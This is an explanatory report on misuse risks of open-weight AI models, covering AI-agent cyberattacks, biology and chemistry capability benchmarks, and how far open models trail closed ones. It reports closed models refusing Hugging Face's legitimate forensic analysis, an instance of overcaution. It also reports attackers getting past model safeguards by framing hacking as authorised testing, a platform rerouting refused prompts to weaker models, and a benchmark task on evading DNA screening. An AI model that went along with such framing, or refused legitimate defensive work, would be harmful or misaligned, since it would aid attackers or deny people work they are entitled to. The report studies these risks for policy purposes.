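Reports of CrowdStrike's findings don't establish which it used. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says the group may have saved money by running models on its own systems, but offers this only as a possibility. Cost alone would hardly have forced it to. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the $3 per million that Together AI charges for input to Kimi K3, this would come to:

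1,400 × $3 = $4,200

That leaves out the agents' output, but a state-backed group could easily afford it, and DeepSeek's smaller models probably cost less.

An FBI alert about ARTEX on 13 November helps to explain why attackers choose DeepSeek. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most used on attacker-controlled ARTEX servers. The FBI attributed this to the models' ability, low price and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The lack of guardrails is consistent with CyberDualEval, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused almost nothing. A customer of a hosted service could get all three advantages.

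Some ARTEX users relied on hosted models. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon recorded a campaign in which attackers stole access keys for AI services and used them to pay for the search for more keys. Attackers running their own copy of a model wouldn't need such keys.

The Vapor Panda campaign therefore shows misuse of a permissive model, but it does not show that the group ran the weights unmonitored. If the group was using DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have closed the group's accounts. Because the weights are public, the group could then have moved to another host or its own machines.

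Withdrawing ARTEX did little to stop its use. Its developer, who publishes as Autumn-27, said the attacks went against the tool's purpose and removed it from GitHub on 8 October. Vapor Panda started using it nine days later. By November, the security company ReversingLabs had identified 11 families of modified copies, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). One copy, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a hidden program that gave outsiders control of the user's computer. Although ARTEX is ordinary software, model weights are equally easy to copy and hard to recall.

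### Other campaigns

Microsoft attributes an October attack on ConnectWise's cloud backup service to Storm-0940, a separate China-aligned group that also used ARTEX. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. It tried to enter more than 2,250 customer accounts, and the security company Huntress found at least 162 compromised, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. Some news reports wrongly say that all 2,250 were breached. Coverage of Microsoft's findings doesn't name the model, so it is unclear whether open weights helped.

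The models used are known for a series of attacks on South Korean financial companies, which exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. The attacker ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and used GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6 and Claude for other work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably one person in China seeking money. Because the attacker switched freely between models, they could probably have carried out the attacks without any particular one.

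Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that four other groups mainly used Claude, a closed model, in attacks between May and August, with DeepSeek as a supplement. One group compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations using two Claude models and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Another attacked government bodies in Brazil and Colombia, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, which it accessed through an intermediary in China. All four groups got past the models' safeguards, often by presenting the hacking as authorised security testing. Open-weight models gave the groups an extra option, but they could evidently do much of this work with closed models.

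Kaspersky, another security company, described a campaign in which Chinese-speaking operators used a different framework, CyberStrikeAI, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in manually and waited two weeks before installing software that let the model act. Three to four days later, they controlled administrator accounts. The model did roughly the part of an attack that The Last Ones tests, since that test also starts inside the network.

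The attacks described in Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* may be the clearest case of a privately run model. The article says the model ran on the attackers' own server. If so, no AI company could have seen the requests. But the article doesn't name the model, and people sometimes say a model runs on a server when the server only passes requests to a hosted service.

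The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 offers some evidence that openness itself attracts attackers. It told Bloomberg that DeepSeek is popular with Chinese hackers because it performs well and they can customise it (*China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, 2026). Public weights make a model much easier to customise. TeamT5 also says state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they adopted AI, but it couldn't always identify which model they used, and the groups might have expanded for other reasons too.

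### How reliable the evidence is

Most of these attributions come from security companies, which also sell protection against the attacks. CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda's operators told agents to look for computers without CrowdStrike's Falcon software, and it advises organisations to install products such as Falcon. The finding may well be true, but it also advertises Falcon. The FBI's alert is not fully independent confirmation, because most of its details about particular cases come from companies.

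A statement from the Greek government partly supports CrowdStrike's account. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* reports that the head of Greece's cybersecurity authority confirmed that a known Chinese group had broken into the foreign ministry. The newspaper links the breach to Vapor Panda because the details resemble CrowdStrike's Greek case, but CrowdStrike did not name the organisation that was attacked.

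Rohit Nambiar, who co-wrote Google's report on ARTEX, called the activity it covered a "warning shot" by low-skilled attackers and said there was no evidence yet of hacking without a human in the loop. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, however, said an ARTEX agent acting autonomously attacked its network in September and took 12 minutes to go from entry to full control of a system. The two accounts may be compatible, because an agent can carry out every step of an attack alone after a person has picked the target.

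CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. Attacks probably increased, but part of the rise may reflect better detection, because companies had just learned what traces ARTEX leaves and were looking for them. The FBI published its alert during a run of outages at Microsoft and American banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence that ARTEX caused any of them.

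In September, the British defence think tank RUSI judged that most documented criminal activity involving AI had used closed models. Its paper *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* nevertheless urges Britain to clarify its investigatory powers before criminals routinely use open models. The judgement predates the October reports on ARTEX and the FBI's finding that Chinese models dominate on attackers' servers, so it may already be out of date for attacks by AI agents. It could still hold for other crimes, such as fraud.

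### Why investigators rarely see private use

Closed models also dominate the record because Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports of the misuse they find in their logs, while no developer has logs from private copies of open-weight models.

Investigators at the victim's end can't easily fill this gap. In the attacks Kaspersky studied, all the model's reasoning happened on the attackers' side, and the victim's computer only received commands. Investigators might infer from logs of those commands that a machine was issuing them, but they usually couldn't identify the model or its host. CrowdStrike could name Vapor Panda's main model, and the models used by the South Korean attacker and the four earlier groups, because all these attackers had left files or servers exposed. A more careful attacker would have left much less evidence, and even with what it found, CrowdStrike could not identify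 the second commercial model that Vapor Panda used.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how far this could distort the record. Suppose 100 groups use closed models and 100 use private copies of open ones. Developers catch 30 of the groups on closed services, and outside investigators find five more of those and five of the groups with private copies. The share of recorded cases that involve closed models is then:

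35 ÷ (35 + 5) = 87.5%

The true share is 50%. This doesn't prove that there is much hidden misuse. The preference for closed models may be partly real, because hosted models are easier to use than private ones and attackers have repeatedly got what they wanted from Claude. The record can't show how common private use is.

### Hugging Face's investigation

Defenders also have reasons to want models that don't refuse. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators needed to understand how the attackers' code worked. CBS News reports that the closed models Claude Opus and Fable blocked this analysis because their safeguards misclassified it as an attempted attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

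A closed developer could solve part of this problem by checking who its customers are and relaxing the filters for trusted investigators. But an organisation under attack may not have time to apply, and it may not want to send stolen data or details of its network to another company. It can avoid both difficulties by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

The more than 70 companies that signed the July letter in support of open weights argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) says that open models are important for authorised security testing and that restrictions would not stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced capabilities. The four groups that mostly used Claude are evidence for that last point, since they got around the restrictions on a closed service.

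### Who gains more from equal access

Attackers and defenders don't benefit equally from access to the same model. The attacks on record mostly exploited weaknesses that defenders already know how to fix, such as stolen passwords, old keys and systems without the latest updates. Defenders often lack the staff and time to fix them, and a model that finds another hundred problems may only add to the backlog. An attacker needs just one of those problems and can exploit it immediately, while a defender may have to test an update and wait for a chance to install it. The FBI warns that ARTEX is especially good at finding systems that organisations neglect, such as supplier portals and old services.

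Defenders have some advantages. They know their own networks and can search them openly. ARTEX also leaves many traces, including hundreds of log entries from failed attempts and its own name in some of the files it creates. Kaspersky found that AI had not yet made attacks fundamentally harder to detect, because the commands reaching a victim's computer were familiar. But someone has to be monitoring alerts as they arrive, and an attacker who gains privileged access in three hours leaves little time to respond.

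For now, equal access to open-weight models probably helps attackers more than defenders at organisations with neglected systems and few security staff, which include many schools, hospitals and smaller government bodies. A large bank with constant monitoring could gain at least as much as its attackers. Software companies may gain the most, because finding and fixing one flaw before release can protect every customer.

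## Biological and chemical weapons

Open-weight models now score above human experts on several written tests of laboratory knowledge. But in a large experiment in a real laboratory, novices with AI models did little better than novices with only the internet.

### Where a model could help

A model can find published research and explain it to someone who couldn't follow it alone, or turn scattered information into a plan. It can also troubleshoot a failed experiment by working out from a description what probably went wrong. A search engine is poor at this because scientists mostly publish the experiments that worked. Finally, a model can do design work, such as planning pieces of DNA for an experiment.

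A model's advice doesn't supply controlled materials or equipment. Sellers can check their customers, and many companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences. Much laboratory skill is also tacit, meaning that people learn it by watching and practising. Chemical weapons are further limited because a chemical doesn't reproduce or spread from person to person, so the harm depends on how much of it the attacker can make.

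### Written tests of laboratory knowledge

The best-known test of troubleshooting is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists wrote its questions, which cover practical laboratory problems and exclude explicitly hazardous material. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model must pick all the correct ones and no others. Four statements allow 15 possible selections and ten allow 1,023, so a random guess succeeds at most 7% of the time.

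The American start-up Reflection AI published its *Beam Model Technical Report* in November 2026 to accompany Beam, its first open-weight model. The report gives results for 13 open-weight models, and the table shows how some of the best-known ones did on four tests. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Reflection used only the 107 of its 279 questions that have no images.

| Test | Subject | Expert reference score | Open-weight models |
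|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 21.1% | GLM-5.2 56.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 52%, Kimi K3 50.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 31% | GLM-5.2 60.7%; Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max 60% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory work | 33% | Kimi K3 59.3%, Qwen3.8 Max 59% |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems, answered in free text | 14% | Kimi K3 47.9%, Qwen3.8 Max 43.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 38.2%, GLM-5.3 37.5% |

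Beam scored highest on the pathogen test, at 61%, but the top five models were within one point of each other. All 13 models exceeded the expert score.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues. A real laboratory team would probably do better. The World-Class Biology scores also have a weakness, because Reflection had three open-weight models grade the answers, including Kimi K2.6, the predecessor of the top-scoring model.

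Even the best of these scores leaves many wrong answers, which a trained biologist is more likely to catch than a novice.

Reflection tested no closed models, so its results don't measure how far open-weight models trail them. In 2025, the leading closed model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the full Virology Capabilities Test, even on questions in the experts' own specialities.

### ABC-Bench

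*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tests whether models can do biological work on a computer, as well as answer questions about it. The model works as an agent with programming tools on three tasks: designing short pieces of DNA that join into a longer sequence, getting a design past the kind of screening that DNA suppliers use, and writing instructions for a laboratory robot. Each task is a step someone might take to acquire a dangerous sequence, but the benchmark doesn't cover every step.

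The experts were biologists with a doctorate or similar experience and at least two years of programming. They had up to five hours per task. The scores are averages that include partial credit and exclude attempts that a model refused.

| | DNA design | Getting past screening | Laboratory robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 33% | 22% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | 76% | 57% | 57% |
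| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (closed) | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 91% | Refused every time | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 100%, but refused more than half | Refused every time | 90% |

The closed models were generally more capable, but two of the three refused the most dangerous task outright, even though the testers had worded the request to hide its purpose. The open-weight models attempted it and beat the average expert. Gemini, the third closed model, also attempted it and did best.

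The gap between models and experts is smaller than the averages suggest. According to the percentiles that Liu and colleagues report for DNA design, Kimi K2.5 beat seven of the 12 experts with a score of 75%, while Qwen3.5 beat 11 with 76%. Four experts must therefore have scored about 75%, and the seven weakest must have scored close to zero for all 12 to average 33%. Liu and colleagues note that biologists would normally use a dedicated design program for this task instead of writing code, and that several of the experts made coding errors. The test probably measured the experts' programming skill as much as their knowledge of biology.

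Newer open-weight models have improved at DNA design. In Reflection's tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced a fully correct design in every attempt. Kimi K3 was the best of the 13 models tested at getting past screening, with a score of 46.2%. This score isn't comparable with Kimi K2.5's 44%, because Reflection used a different scoring method, with AI models as judges.

Liu and colleagues also tried one task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the robot's instructions, a person loaded them and passed any error messages back to the model, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments. Such automation could eventually replace some of the manual skill that novices lack, but for now it requires a suitable robot, the right materials and someone to set them up.

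### Refusals in biology

Reflection also measured refusals with a SecureBio test of 398 high-risk biology requests. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of them, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%. All 13 models answered nearly all of the 144 harmless questions. American companies made the three models with the highest refusal rates, but an attacker can train the refusals out of those models too.

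### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help people do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, about half of them from biological fields, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

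The participants had five tasks, which together resembled making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers provided equipment and an inventory of materials but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose what they needed. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group anyone was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be meaningful. Most people in both groups failed despite having a fully equipped laboratory, which is good evidence that hands-on skill remains a barrier.

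The models did seem to help with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. When the researchers split the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

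Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are compatible with anything from some reduction in success to a large increase. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least somewhat.

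Small gains could add up for someone who has to succeed at several tasks in a row. If three independent tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would become:

1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42 ≈ 2.9 times as likely

The trial showed little sign of this. Hong and colleagues estimated 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The baseline also matters, because an attacker whose chance of success rises from 0.1% to 0.14% is still very likely to fail.

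### What the null result rules out

The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models could turn an average novice into a competent laboratory worker within eight weeks, but it does not rule out that they gave some help. The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a group of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

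Participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph of their work, and the models often suggested the wrong materials for the DNA task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text. A determined attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks, but would also have to find the materials, set up a laboratory and join all the stages together, none of which the participants had to do.

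The trial used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but it is still relevant to open-weight models. The organisers had the safety filters switched off, as they would be in a private copy of an open-weight model. One of the models was o3, and OpenAI's fine-tuned version of gpt-oss roughly matched it on written biology tests. People could therefore download a model with broadly similar knowledge before the trial had finished, although gpt-oss couldn't read images.

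Novices gained much more from AI models on tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people without biology expertise difficult biological problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI models, again from mid-2025, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the best from them. Nearly 90% of participants said safeguards gave them little difficulty.

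The 4.16 is for accuracy on questions and the 1.42 is for success in a laboratory, so they can't be compared directly. But the same generation of models produced a clear benefit on the questions and an uncertain one in the laboratory. The most likely reason is that the models supplied knowledge, while the laboratory novices were also short of practical skill.

### A small trial with Kimi K3

Reflection ran a newer trial, on paper only, with 20 people who had no scientific background. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, and a specialist scored what they wrote.

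The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

The trial's design doesn't support so firm a conclusion. Every participant had a model, so the trial can't measure uplift over the internet alone. The average also obscures the one high score, which matters because a mass-casualty attack would need only one capable person. One success in ten leaves the true rate very uncertain, as it did for Kimi K3's single completion of The Last Ones. The high scorer may also have been unusually able, and a good written plan is still far from a working weapon. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

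### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's safety policy distinguishes help for novices who want to recreate known biological weapons from help for experts. In small trials in 2025, Claude Opus 4 made novices notably better at planning how to acquire such a weapon. Zhang and colleagues write that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put the model under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3.

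Claude Opus 4 was also among the models in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where novices showed no clear gain in completing the work. Anthropic's participants planned, while Hong's had to carry out experiments, so the findings don't contradict each other. A model can therefore cross a company's threshold without anyone having shown that it helps people make anything. Anthropic's threshold triggers precautions and doesn't measure how many attacks would succeed.

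In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic says its 2025 models were "well below the threshold where they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user" in dangerous research, but that it can't give the same assurance about current models. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic therefore restricts how newer models such as Claude Fable 5 respond to a wide range of biology questions whose answers have both peaceful and dangerous uses.

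Closed models were already beating virologists on written tests in 2025, when Anthropic considered its own models well below the level that would help an expert. The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also beat experts on this kind of test, but their scores don't show whether they have reached that level. Outsiders would need trials with trained scientists to find out.

### What monitoring caught

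The September report describes five biological cases that Anthropic found and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Everyone involved was a working scientist. Anthropic says it can't "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

In one case, a user asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. A safety classifier blocked the request. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. Such research can also help with vaccines, so the text of the request alone would not have revealed the most worrying fact, which was the military link.

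In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones. Anthropic could see the project take shape across many messages, which no single message would have shown.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes them all as potentially concerning, but Anthropic says most were ordinary civilian science. Investigators have to identify the few that warrant concern, and may upset legitimate scientists in the process.

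The user behind the grant application reached Claude through an intermediary platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude refused a prompt, the platform automatically sent it to other companies' models with weaker safeguards. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned under new identities. A refusal by the strictest model therefore achieves less when a more permissive model can perform the same task. It is unclear from reports of the case whether any of the substitutes were open-weight.

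### If an open-weight model reached the same level

Anthropic couldn't rule out that its current models would help an expert develop biological weapons, but it could release them because it can restrict biology questions and tighten its filters later. If the developer of an equally capable open-weight model had the same uncertainty, it would have to decide whether to release the model knowing it couldn't correct a mistake afterward.

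Novices would probably gain the least from such a release, because better advice wouldn't give them the practical skill that the participants in Hong's trial lacked. Scientists like those in Anthropic's five cases already have that skill, and the model could give them expertise in a neighbouring field or save them months of planning. A state programme that wanted to keep its work secret could run the model on its own machines, where no company would see messages like the thousands that exposed the virus researcher.

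The first open-weight model at this level would add the most risk, because users would no longer need to get past a closed developer's checks. After that, governments would have to rely on other barriers, such as screening DNA orders, though these are less effective against a state that controls its own suppliers.

### Chemical weapons

There is less public evidence on chemistry. Reflection tested 13 models on 408 multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which covers knowledge close to that needed for a weapon but omits the most sensitive material. GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%, GLM-5.2 77.5% and Kimi K3 77%. The lowest score was 58.6%, and random guessing would give 25%.

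Reflection gives no expert score for comparison. Multiple-choice questions are also easier than open ones because the right answer is among the options. The results show that these models contain a lot of relevant chemistry knowledge, but testing whether it helps anyone make a weapon would require a trial like Hong's, but for chemistry.

### Biological design models

Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released with open weights in 2025, is trained on the genomes of many forms of life. It can estimate the effect of a genetic change or generate new sequences. Scientists use such models to study disease and design treatments, but someone might also be able to use one to design a more harmful virus or toxin.

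Refusal training offers little protection for biological sequence models, because users enter a sequence rather than a request that states a purpose. Developers rely more on choosing what data to train on. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on those viruses.

In 2025, tests using BioRiskEval, a benchmark for such models, showed that further training could quickly restore some of the missing ability. They also showed that the original model already held some useful information about the excluded viruses, presumably learned from related sequences.

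A model that regains an ability on a test may still be far from able to design a working virus. *ViroBench* (2026) covers 66 models trained on genetic sequences and finds that the sequences a model rates as most plausible often lack the structure needed to function. Some tests may also exaggerate what models can do. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a model can solve some sequence tests by using simple statistical patterns, such as the proportions of DNA letters.

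For now, design models mainly help specialists, who know what to ask for and can make and test the result. Language models could widen that group by running the design software for users, a skill that Liu and colleagues say future tests of AI agents should cover. A developer that assesses a language model and a design model separately could miss what a person might do with both together.

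## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

On most broad tests, closed models reach a new level of ability first, and open-weight models match them some months later. This lag is roughly how long governments have to prepare before anyone can download an equally capable model. Independent estimates from 2026 range from about three to ten months, and they differ largely because researchers used different tests.

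### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag, a researcher takes an open-weight model's score, finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as well on the same test, and subtracts the release dates. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives this as a formula:

gap = D − T

An open model's lag is the time from when a closed model first reached the same score to the open model's release. For example, OpenAI released its closed model o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released its open model R1, which matched o1-preview on several tests, on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later.

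The lag measures how long open-weight models take to match a closed model's score, not how much better the best closed model is by then. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's general index, 3.4 months after the closed model GPT-5.4 reached that level. By June, Claude Fable 5, another closed model, scored 60.

The same lag can also hide a growing difference in ability. UK AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. With a constant six-month lag, closed models could handle tasks longer than open ones by a factor of:

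2^(6/8) ≈ 1.7 at the slower rate

2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4 at the faster rate

### UK AISI's comparison

In July 2026, UK AISI matched two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. It used its narrow tasks, which test individual hacking skills, and its cyber ranges, including The Last Ones.

| Open-weight model | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
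| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

UK AISI concluded that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. Four months is GLM-5.2's lag on individual skills, and seven is its lag on whole attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro probably trails by more than seven months on The Last Ones, because it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading closed models for hacking.

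The institute had found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed ones by six to ten months. It ran those earlier tests internally, so outsiders can't check how similar the two comparisons were.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though that helps only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds. UK AISI used other hosting companies for the open-weight models, so its own costs may have differed.

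UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has fewer ranges. It also says the findings apply only to cyber operations and don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Other tests give other answers

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subjects and found it about eight months behind leading closed models, level with GPT-5. In its own report, DeepSeek rated the model roughly on a par with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Those models were only two to three months older than V4 Pro. The estimated gap therefore depends on who tests the model and how.

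Part of the difference may come from whether developers can see the test. *How far behind are open models* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to similar ones. However, the private figure may be too high, because some testers keep their questions secret by using outside hosts, which sometimes run open-weight models in ways that slightly reduce their performance.

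*Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from an estimate of three months in October 2025. The current gap is eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and Epoch AI compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was longer on specialised tests, at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture and six to seven months for cyber tasks.

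Researchers also disagree about the trend. UK AISI found that the lag had narrowed, CAISI found that it was widening, and Artificial Analysis' index showed little change. For hacking, half a year is a reasonable rough estimate of the lag, since UK AISI and Epoch AI separately reached similar figures. The evidence that the lag is growing or shrinking is much weaker.

### Had an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview by December?

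Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, an equivalent would appear between August and November. In June, UK AISI warned that open models could soon gain similar cyber abilities, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

By early December, no published test had shown an open-weight model matching GPT-5.5 or Claude Mythos Preview on UK AISI's hardest tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, and that they completed The Last Ones in two and three of ten attempts, respectively. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and completed Cooling Tower, an industrial range that the first version had failed to complete, in three of ten. Kimi K3 completed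 The Last Ones once in July, and UK AISI's *Blog* lists no later cyber comparison of open and closed models.

Epoch AI's cyber index comes closest to measuring this gap. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, rank GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model, level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. Counting back from the study's publication in October gives March or April, which would make GLM-5.3 roughly level with Mythos Preview. The usual method is to count from release, so GLM-5.3 had probably not caught up with Mythos Preview.

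Three smaller tests published in November were more favourable to open-weight models:

- The testing company Vals had models attack two simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, while OpenAI's Daybreak, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.
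- The Israeli firm A Security planted flaws in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports.
- In BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 of 100 web security exercises. Claude Opus 5 led with 22.

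These reports may understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones in ability, because none includes a score for Mythos Preview and filters may have lowered the scores of the publicly available closed models.

The forecast was therefore about right for finding flaws in websites. It remains unconfirmed for complete network attacks and advanced exploits, partly because nobody has published the necessary tests of the newest open-weight models.

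### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can shorten the lag because imitating a good answer is easier than discovering how to produce one. The developer needs access to the stronger model's answers but not its weights.

American officials and companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. The White House has accused Moonshot, and Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters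 report carried by The Business Times.

Reuters journalists also reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements. They concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). Distillation therefore looks common, but neither the documents nor Anthropic's count shows how much it contributed to any particular model. Moonshot could have both improved its architecture and used distillation.

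Closed developers now block more attempts to distill their models, which may already be slowing their competitors. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Another unnamed source said Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. If so, one company's safeguards will have a limited effect while others leave their models exposed.

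### Computing power

Chinese developers also have less computing power than American ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. US export rules limited shipments of advanced chips to China, so some Chinese companies rented such chips in other countries.

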